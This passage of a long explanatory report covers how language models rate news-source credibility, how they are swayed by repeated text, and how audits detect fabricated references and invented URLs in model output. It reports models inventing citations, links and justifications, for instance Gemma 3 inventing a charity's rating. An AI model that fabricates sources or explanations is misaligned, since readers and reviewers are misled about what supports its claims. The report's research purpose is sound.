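Among sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models also flagged right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extreme rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training data, so the models fail to distinguish ordinary right-leaning journalism from conspiracy sites. A filter that used these labels unchecked would treat right-leaning outlets more harshly for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

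Giving the models only a site's web address, without its homepage, made little difference. Gemini's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models had apparently learned these outlets' reputations from what people have written about them, and their ratings largely reflected those reputations. This is useful for well-known sites but not for sites that nobody has written about.

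The same limitation showed up in a July 2026 test of 60 sites by Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 20 of the sites low, 20 medium and 20 high. Thirty had appeared after December 2024. The others were established, but the test used only their recent articles. Relying on its own knowledge, GPT-5.5 put 55.7% of the sites in the right category, where random guessing would get a third.

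Eldifrawi and colleagues also asked smaller models about individual new sites, and the explanations show how a model can base a rating on a site's name. Llama 3.3 rated migrationcenter.co.uk medium because it appeared to offer immigration services. It didn't, and Media Bias/Fact Check rated it low. For gooddaytemple.com, which also had a low rating, Gemma 3 invented a Californian charity with a four-star score from a charity evaluator, so its answer reads like the result of lateral reading. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often models guess this way.

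A slower method did much better on the 60 sites, with 92% accuracy. It never sees the site's name. For each article, Llama 3.3 compares the content with Google search results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. The system then gives recent articles more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the newest year counts fully, and one from nine years earlier counts a tenth as much. A decision tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no tests, turns the weighted totals into a rating of low, medium or high. The tree was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites, so it could learn the cutoffs between ratings. GPT-5.5 had no such training, which may explain part of the gap between them.

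The method also needs enough articles from each site. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News low on credibility, but in a wider test on sites with varying numbers of articles, the method rated it high because the data contained only one Fox News article, which was neutral and accurate. None of the errors that Eldifrawi and colleagues examined involved a site with eight or more articles. Reading eight articles and searching for evidence on each takes far more work than a lookup, but a filter only has to do it once for each new site and again when the site changes.

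### How models weigh conflicting sources

Language models also use source reputation when they answer questions from retrieved documents, even when they aren't asked to rate sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured this in 13 openly available models in *Whose Facts Win?* They invented people, buildings and events, and gave each model two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model chose between the two answers, first without sources and then with a source attached to each table. The sources were also fictional, so that a real newspaper's reputation couldn't affect the result.

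The measure is a simple subtraction:

preference for source A = probability of A's answer with sources named − probability of A's answer without sources

If naming the sources raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 70%, that counts as a preference of 20 percentage points. On average over 7,440 pairs of tables, the models generally favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences roughly match how a cautious reader might rank unfamiliar sources.

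Repetition overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues put a government agency's table against two copies of a conflicting table from social media, and every model switched to the social media answer. To find out why, they varied how the second copy appeared:

| What supported the social media answer | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, each from a different user | 33.9 |
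| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that named two users as its sources | 6.2 |

Adding a second source made little difference unless the text appeared twice, and a second copy from the same source counted almost as much as one from a new source. A sensible person would give more weight to a new source than to repetition, although people are also more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before.

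Instructing the models to judge the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model worked better, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Asking a model which source is more credible also doesn't reliably predict which one it will favor when choosing between facts. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its choices showed.

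The experiment used small and medium-sized models, invented facts and forced choices, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems. The weakness would matter a great deal because copying is easy. A rumour on 20 scraper sites (sites that automatically republish others' text) could outweigh a single official denial. Removing near-identical passages before the model reads them can reduce the risk, but Schuster and colleagues warn that this is harder with real documents, where several outlets may have independently confirmed the same fact.

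Giving a model explicit source ratings helps a little. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 611 claims for which a Google search returned pages on both sides, then tested three models on them using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

| How the pipeline used the ratings | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Told the model about each source's rating along with the passage | +0.8 to +2.3 |
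| Removed pages from low-rated sources | 0 to +0.2 |
| Moved passages from higher-rated sources up the list | −2.5 to −4.1 |

Moving passages from well-rated sites up the list did harm because such a site may contain nothing relevant to the claim. Removing pages from dubious sites also sometimes removes the evidence that exposes a falsehood. A basic problem with the test matters more than any of these gains. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 claims, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right 79.5% of the time, about as often as the best of these set-ups. Better measures that give both answers equal weight also showed modest gains from telling the model about the ratings.

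### What AI assistants cite

Domain ratings can be used to check the sources that chatbots choose when they search the web. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) took 100 fact-checked claims about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, some written as a user who wanted to check the claim and others as a user who already believed it. They then looked up ratings for the cited sites, mostly in Media Bias/Fact Check.

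| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to non-credible sites | Average sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

The remaining citations went to sites in between, such as social media. Even a non-credible share of 2% can affect many conversations. GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and around one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. For questions about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. The wording of the question mattered less. GPT-4o's non-credible share was 2.7% for users who believed the claim and 1.8% for those checking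 it.

The assistants would probably do worse on fresh rumours, which fact-checkers haven't written about yet, than they did in this test. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim in the test, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of conversations.

AI search engines don't seem to choose better sources than traditional search engines do. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3 on the first page. Of all the sites that appeared, 37% turned up only in AI answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that AI search brought no overall gain in credibility, political neutrality or safety from malicious sites.

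The engines' credibility averages reflect a few frequently cited sites more than how carefully each engine chooses its sources. Wikipedia accounts for almost a third of the rated citations and scores −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, so an engine that cites it often gets a low average. Gemini, which had the lowest credibility scores, drew 41% of its rated citations from Wikipedia. Bing scored best largely because 28% of its rated results pointed to bing.com, which has a score of 6.3.

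Source ratings don't show whether a cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. In the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, a source's quality was largely independent of whether it supported the claim.

### Good outlets that err and sites without a record

A domain rating treats everything on a site as equally reliable, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is rarely or never true. Low-rated sites often republish accurate stories from news agencies, for instance. Ratings can also miss misleading sources. Ge and colleagues found that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated only 30% of the sources that misled on the claims they studied as unreliable. The other 70% had an acceptable rating or none at all. The people annotating the data did worse, judging 69.8% of the misleading sources that the website had flagged to be trustworthy.

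These claims were chosen because they were hard, with evidence on both sides, so a filter would probably catch more than 30% in an ordinary stream. Even so, the result is a reason not to accept a claim just because it appeared in a respectable source.

A filter also needs a way to handle sites that nobody has rated. Vykopal and colleagues left them out of their percentages, which is sensible for a study, but a filter can't leave out a claim that somebody is waiting to read. Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from the Iffy index a perfect score in that column, so What Does It Mean has a 1.00 there despite scoring close to zero elsewhere. Llama 3.3 gave gooddaytemple.com a low rating because it had no information about it. That happened to match Media Bias/Fact Check's rating, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to any honest new site.

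AI adds to the number of unrated sites, because anyone can now fill a new site with articles in an afternoon. It is best to treat "unrated" as a separate category and send claims from those sites to another check. Treating them as "bad" would hurt small local outlets, specialist blogs and sites in languages that raters don't cover well, which are often the only places that report on their subject.

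Author records pose the same problem on a smaller scale. An editor can look up a writer's earlier work in a minute, and the record is somewhat informative. For example, authors who cite non-existent works tend to have published little. But so has everyone who is just starting out, and a common name can make it hard to tell whose record it is.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, 200 of them from newcomers, and that invented references appear in 5% of the newcomers' manuscripts and 1% of the others (rates made up for illustration). Rejecting every newcomer would stop 10 of the 18 manuscripts with invented references, but it would also turn away 190 without them. Being a newcomer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, which is high enough to help decide whose references to check first but far too low to justify rejecting anyone. Rejection would also keep newcomers from building the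 record they lack.

### Who rates the raters

A poor rating can drive away a publisher's readers and advertisers, so publishers fight over ratings. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Techdirt, which openly sides with NewsGuard, traces the conflict to complaints from the conservative broadcaster Newsmax and treats the FTC's actions as an attack on free speech in *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026). The case has reached a federal appeals court in Washington, where judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer how an FTC investigation and a merger settlement in the advertising industry had harmed the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

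Whether NewsGuard is biased is a separate question from whether the government may act against it. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, announced a study that found no bias against conservative outlets. The researchers said that small, highly partisan sites often lack editorial procedures and transparency, so they lose points under NewsGuard's criteria whatever their politics. One of the researchers, Jana Lasser, also worked on the comparison of six rating sets, so the study isn't entirely independent confirmation.

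The combined score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings and still gives Newsmax only 0.29 out of 1, so NewsGuard isn't alone in rating Newsmax poorly. Critics can reply that the other raters share NewsGuard's outlook, and Lin and colleagues concede that averaging can't remove a bias common to all the raters. A filter builder can't settle that dispute but can record which list led to each rejection, so that a publisher who objects knows which rating to challenge.

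### Why a rating for the AI system says little about one answer

Rating chatbots the way NewsGuard rates newspapers can help people choose which one to use. But the rating is useless as a check in a filter that receives answers from only one system. Every answer gets the same rating, so the filter either flags them all or passes them all. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the rating can supply only a rough base rate.

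That base rate also varies within a single system. In tests by Vykopal and colleagues, GPT-5 switched itself into a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its rated citations went to credible sites, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The thinking may have helped, or GPT-5 may have switched modes for questions that had better sources available. Either way, a user who saw only the name "GPT-5" wouldn't know which rate applied.

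A chatbot with a good average can still give some badly sourced answers. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sites, averaging 1.1%, but when an answer did include one, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer rested on such sites. A filter therefore has to check the sources behind each answer, not just the chatbot's average.

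## Checking that a cited work exists

A filter can check a citation by looking up the cited work, and works cited by language models often don't exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4% of the 24,518 responses, the models named a work that the researchers couldn't find in any of four large indexes.

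The rate of invented references ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, and it invented 21.3% of the references it did give. The test was probably harder than everyday use, because the removed reference was itself fabricated in 50 of the 69 passages, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. In everyday use, a chatbot with web search can also copy a reference instead of recalling one.

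The models also made mistakes about real papers. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest. A reader can still find the paper, so the citation isn't hallucinated in the strict sense, but some tools and audits count it as hallucinated.

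### How a lookup works

Invented references look convincing because models often build them from real parts. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes a reference to a nonexistent 2022 review of single-session mental health treatments in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The listed first author does research on that subject and has published with the listed co-authors. The volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI (the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article) starts the way that journal's DOIs do, but it leads nowhere.

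Checking tools differ in detail but follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract the reference list from the document. This is easy from a source file and error-prone from a PDF, where page breaks and lost spaces garble the entries.
2. Parse each entry, which means splitting it into title, authors, year, journal and identifier.
3. Resolve the identifier and compare the record it leads to with the entry. A working identifier isn't enough, since one of the 26 models gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.
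4. Search for the title in several databases, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, because none of them covers everything, and compare the authors.
5. Search the web for whatever is left.
6. Have a person look at the rest.

The fourth step needs a rule for deciding when two titles are the same. A common one counts the single-character changes that would turn one title into the other:

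similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer title)

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) accepts a match when the title similarity is 0.9 or above. An 80-character title can then differ by eight characters, which allows for typos but can also let through a title with one short word swapped for another. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) addresses this by also requiring every substantial word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

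For the last step, the *Nature* reporters opened the link or DOI, then searched the web, then checked the cited journal's archive. The archive is often the best evidence that a work doesn't exist. A database may have missed an article, but if the reference gives a volume and pages, the journal's archive shows what is on them.

### 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, ran most of this procedure on 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers). Their program checked only titles, so a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passed.

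The first search, in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of the references and left 4.9%, or more than five million, unmatched. Manual checks showed that many of these were news items and other non-academic sources, or titles that the software had parsed badly. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removed entries that didn't look like academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Better title extraction and another search cut it to 1.54%. The rest went to Google Scholar, where a reference passed if the search found the work or showed that several papers had cited the same title.

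Some real works still failed every search, and Zhao and colleagues had no practical way to tell them from invented ones across millions of entries. The unmatched share had been roughly steady in the years before language models, up to late 2022, so they took that level as the pipeline's ordinary error rate and counted only the later increase as hallucinations. If 1.0% of references had failed before and 1.4% failed later, the estimate would be 0.4% (these numbers are made up). This method estimates the rate of fake references in an archive but doesn't identify which ones are fake. It also assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed constant. If authors had started citing more obscure or very recent works for some other reason, the method would count the extra failures as hallucinations.

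| Archive | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. Most affected papers contained a few bad references among many good ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1.

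Existing safeguards caught few of these references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected contained non-existent citations at several times the rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of such citations still got through. The moderators weren't auditing reference lists, so this mostly reflects how poorly a general quality check detects the problem. Peer review did no better. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the published version.

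Last authors on papers that cited non-existent works had published fewer papers up to 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. The difference was 62% on arXiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed because these authors had started publishing much faster, so an editor who looks only at recent publications would see little difference.

A famous name in a reference is not good evidence that the cited work exists. When a hallucinated reference credited a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers in comparable real references.

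Across arXiv's subfields, the hallucination rate correlated moderately (0.441) with the estimated use of language models in abstracts, so estimated use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between fields. The same pattern held for individual papers. A strong correlation would have been surprising, because authors who have a model write the abstract don't necessarily let it choose the references.

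### Why two audits of PubMed Central disagree

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, checked references by identifier instead of title. They took PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number. Their program compared each reference with the PubMed record for that number. They screened the mismatches using software filters, a language model that removed those caused only by formatting, and searches of four databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

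The letter gives the trend in two measures that are easy to confuse. One counts papers with at least one fabricated reference, and the other counts fabricated references.

| Period | Papers affected | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (3.5 per 10,000) | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 (22 per 10,000) | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (36 per 10,000) | 56.9 |

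Affected papers in early 2026 thus had about 1.6 fabricated references on average. Across the whole audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two, Topaz told Retraction Watch in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*.

These rates are far lower than the ones Zhao and colleagues found. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues put the share in the same archive at 0.27% a few months earlier, about twenty times as high.

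Much of the gap probably comes from the 23% of references that the *Lancet* audit left out because they had no PubMed number. Most of these were websites, books and similar material, but a work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit included a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. The team also didn't measure how many fabrications its filters removed. The *Lancet* count is therefore a minimum, while the higher estimate depends on the baseline staying flat. The true rate probably lies between them, but we can't tell where from these audits.

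Conference papers in computer science, where people took up language models early, have higher rates. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own program, RefChecker, to scan accepted papers from four conferences. They counted references to non-existent works and references with substantially wrong author lists, but not minor errors such as a wrong year. Usually less than 1% of references failed, but a paper has dozens of references, so even a low rate affects many papers.

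| Audit | Papers | What counts as affected | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2025 | At least one fabricated reference | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five large publishers, 2025 | At least one invalid reference | At least 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language-processing conferences, 2025 | At least one non-existent work | 2.6% (0.3% in 2024) |
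| Russinovich and colleagues | The NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences, 2025 | At least two non-existent works or badly wrong author lists | About 5% |

The figures in the middle two rows are minimums. The *Nature* team checked by hand only the 100 publications that a commercial tool had ranked most suspicious, and Sakai and colleagues looked mainly at citations of papers from their own field's archive or arXiv.

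Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper in one of their scans. At that price, a conference with 20,000 submissions could check every reference list for about $800. The time people spend reviewing the flagged references matters more than that expense.

### When most of the flags are wrong

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools, including RefChecker, on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 good. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, giving a sensitivity of 97%, a false positive rate of 51% and a likelihood ratio of 1.9.

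In the test, nearly a third of the references were bad, and 32 of RefChecker's 68 flags were right. At arXiv's estimated rate of 0.39%, only 390 of every 100,000 references are hallucinated. At the test's error rates, RefChecker would catch about 378 of them and wrongly flag about 50,500 others, so 0.7% of its flags (378 of 50,885) would be right.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 0.39% base rate |
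|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 | 0.7% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 | 0.8% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 | 0.9% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 | 0.8% |

On this sample, HalRef flagged good references as often as bad ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart. But its developer built it for one conference's page layout, which the three documents may not have used.

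These figures are rough. With 71 good references, a measured rate of 51% is compatible with a true rate of about 39% to 62%, even if each reference were an independent test. The references weren't independent, because a tool that misreads one document's layout tends to misread all its references, and one document supplied 65 of the 104. Badalova and Mayr also counted wrong venues, broken DOIs and outdated publication details as problems. Such errors are much more common than invented works, so the 0.39% base rate is too low for the full set of problems they counted.

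RefChecker's false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Russinovich and colleagues ran it with a strict definition of "hallucinated" and used web searches for unresolved cases. It usually labelled under 1% of references as hallucinated, so it can't have been mislabelling half the good ones.

Lowering the false positive rate to 5%, with the same sensitivity, would still give a precision of only about 7% at arXiv's base rate. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.4%. Topaz told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem in the *Lancet* audit. Wrongly flagging one in a thousand of its 97 million references would produce about 97,000 false alarms, compared with the 4,046 fabrications the team found.

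False alarms often have ordinary causes. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, gives the example of a paper whose title the authors had translated into English. *Nature*'s reporters couldn't determine whether some references to regional journals in other languages were real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found that most suspicious references were mismatched details, valid variants or ordinary citation errors, and that 30 in 14 papers were hallucinations. One reader commented under the Retraction Watch article that two of the ten references in the *Lancet* letter itself returned no results when clicked through to Google Scholar.

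In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work, but the corrected rate was 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. İlter repeated the audit after a reader questioned the figure, using the authors' source files instead of PDFs. The first program had run DOIs together with the text that followed them, which made valid DOIs look broken, and it had extracted nothing from 16 papers. It had called 939 citations phantoms. İlter could trace 731 of these to entries in the source files, and none of those was fabricated.

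### Sending flags on to a slower check

Low precision is acceptable if a flag only sends the reference to a better check. Suppose that, in the example of 100,000 references, a web search follows RefChecker, clears 95% of the wrongly flagged references and leaves 95% of the hallucinated ones flagged (rates made up for illustration). About 2,900 references would remain, roughly 360 of them hallucinated, so precision would rise from 0.7% to 12%. A person would have to check 2,900 references instead of 100,000. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because an obscure work missing from the databases is often hard to find on the web too.

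In İlter's second audit, the program verified 8,645 of 9,281 references by itself and set aside web pages, software and a few real works with faulty identifiers. The remaining 326 each needed a second search and a verdict, but only 46 of them needed a search of publishers' pages and other sites. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts and İlter reviewed them.

Naddaf and Quill report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations for ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000, in around 1,000 manuscripts, for manual checking. Senior reviewers looked first, then the programme chairs checked every flagged reference themselves, so at least three people saw each flagged paper. This was a lot of work, but about 18,500 of the 19,525 submissions needed no manual checking. The chairs of another conference, ACL, also had people confirm every flag, and found more than 100 papers citing non-existent works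 after peer reviewers had accepted them.

The number of flags in a paper helps decide which papers to open first. Sakai and colleagues checked all 2,950 papers in which their program had flagged at least one reference:

| Flags in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucinated citation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 86% |

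Any reference list can contain a stray parsing error, but few contain four. Opening only the papers with three or more flags would have meant checking 168 papers instead of 2,950, but it would have found only 96 of the 295 affected papers, because most of them contained one or two suspicious references. An editor with limited time has to choose between the two lists, and a journal that publishes medical reviews may reasonably choose the longer one.

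Reviewers can work through flags faster if the tool shows why it raised each one. *CiteAnchor* (2026) requires any screening system to include the records it found with each flag, so that a reviewer can check the decision. Some free tools already do this. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, a web service that checks up to 500 references a day and explains each flag, for instance by pointing to a mismatched arXiv number.

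A teacher marking one dissertation can check its references with an ordinary chatbot. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, planted ten invented references and ten with corrupted details among 100 citations from student work. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 to check that each one existed, then to check its details field by field. Claude flagged all ten invented references. Gemini flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. Both found only some of the corrupted ones. Ali and Elawady don't report how many of the 80 good references the chatbots wrongly flagged, so the precision is unknown. They recommend that a person review every flag.

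### Fakes that pass

Of the 13 fabrications that İlter found, nine were what the paper calls chimeric references, which combine pieces of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 paper on language models, under its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number finds a real paper, so that check alone wouldn't expose the fabrication. The program had reported only five of the 13 as possible fabrications. The other eight looked like slightly misquoted real titles. An automatic comparison of author names flagged two of the nine chimeric references, and İlter identified the other seven by reading the entries. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so finding one is a good reason to read the rest of that paper's reference list.

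Fake references can also get into the databases. When several papers cite the same non-existent work, Google Scholar may list it as an entry known only from citations, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Their own rule accepted titles that several papers had cited, so some hallucinated references probably passed because others had copied them. A checker should count a database entry as proof only if it leads to the work itself.

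Even a careful author can miss a fabricated reference. Topaz, a medical AI researcher who knew that such tools make things up, described checking all the references in a commentary that an AI tool had polished, but the journal's editor then found a reference that didn't exist. A reference that passes every test here may also lead to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

### Dead links and invented ones

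Chatbots that search the web usually cite pages by URL, which is even easier to check than a reference. A program requests the page and reads the server's status code. But a page that fails to open may never have existed, or it may have since disappeared, as web pages often do.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to classify dead links. It calls a dead link stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. The paper applies this test to answers that ten systems gave to a set of research questions.

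| System | Links that failed | Of all links: no archived copy (probably invented) | Of all links: archived copy (stale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
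| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The stale links are a good sign in one respect, because a system that cites a page that used to exist probably retrieved it from a search index. The four GPT models in the table had no stale links, which suggests that they made up some addresses without retrieving anything. But each had only about 300 to 400 links, so its rates could easily be off by a few percentage points. Gemini's research agent cited the most pages, 113 per question, and had the highest share of invented ones, so a long list of sources isn't evidence that they are real.

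The archive test makes mistakes in both directions. The Wayback Machine missed many real pages, so some links labeled "hallucinated" probably worked once. Rao and colleagues also left out pages that returned a "forbidden" code, because academic publishers often block bots. When they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. A filter that treats every refusal as a dead link would throw out the journal articles readers most want.

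Newer systems did not do clearly better. On questions from 32 academic fields, 8.5% of the links from GPT-5.1 failed, as did 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's failure rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Newer versions of all three have since come out.

Letting the model check its own links fixes most of this. Rao and colleagues gave the three models urlhealth, a short program that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, and let them revise their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. Another 10% to 20% gave no clear result because of paywalls, blocks or timeouts. In a sample of 600 of these, 89% were live or merely blocked.

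A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. It's safer for a pipeline to run the test and remove failing links than to rely on the model to act on the result.

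## Checking that the cited work supports the claim

Claim support means that the cited work contains what the claim attributes to it, whether or not the attributed statement is true. A cited page can exist, load and cover the right subject without containing the claim, so checking support requires a person or a program to read the work.

### Following one claim

Anyone who checks support, by hand or by program, goes through five steps.

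| Step | Rough cost | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into single claims | One model run per answer | Some facts drop out |
| Pair each claim with its citations | Close to nothing | It is unclear which sentences a citation covers |
| Fetch the cited pages | Seconds per page | Paywalls, blocks, pages that have changed |
| Find the relevant passage | Seconds for a model, minutes for a person | The program reads only the start of the page |
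| Judge whether the passage supports the claim | Seconds for a model, a minute or more for a person | Partial support, or support spread over two sources |

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) analysed 7,583 of the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. One overview described Artemis II, NASA's 2026 Moon mission, as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. The program that split the overview into claims kept this as a single claim, although it says both that the mission has a crew and that it orbits the Moon. The program then compared the claim with the text of every page the overview cited. According to one page, the spacecraft would not "even go into lunar orbit" but would loop around the Moon, so the program labelled the claim incorrect.

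The page would have passed a topic check because it is about the same mission. Someone who read only the overview would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

An average overview contains about 13 claims. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 26 minutes per overview, and more than 3,200 hours for the 98,020 claims in the study. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into claims and judge them.

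### Where the steps go wrong

Splitting a text into claims loses some of its facts. Two people examined 1,379 claims that the program had extracted from 100 overviews and found only 24 faulty ones, but the program had missed 273 other facts, about one in six. For example, one overview about the 2026 NFL Draft names ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters, but the extracted claims omit only ESPN. The later steps never check a missed fact, so a filter that deletes only failed claims would leave it in the text.

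Matching citations to claims involves guesswork. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tests research reports with a program that assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but if the citation belongs only to the last sentence, the earlier ones may fail unfairly. Claims that need two sources can also fail unfairly. The claim that Norway's population grew faster than Sweden's may rest on one page for each country. Neither page supports it alone, so a program that tests one page at a time records two failures for a sound claim.

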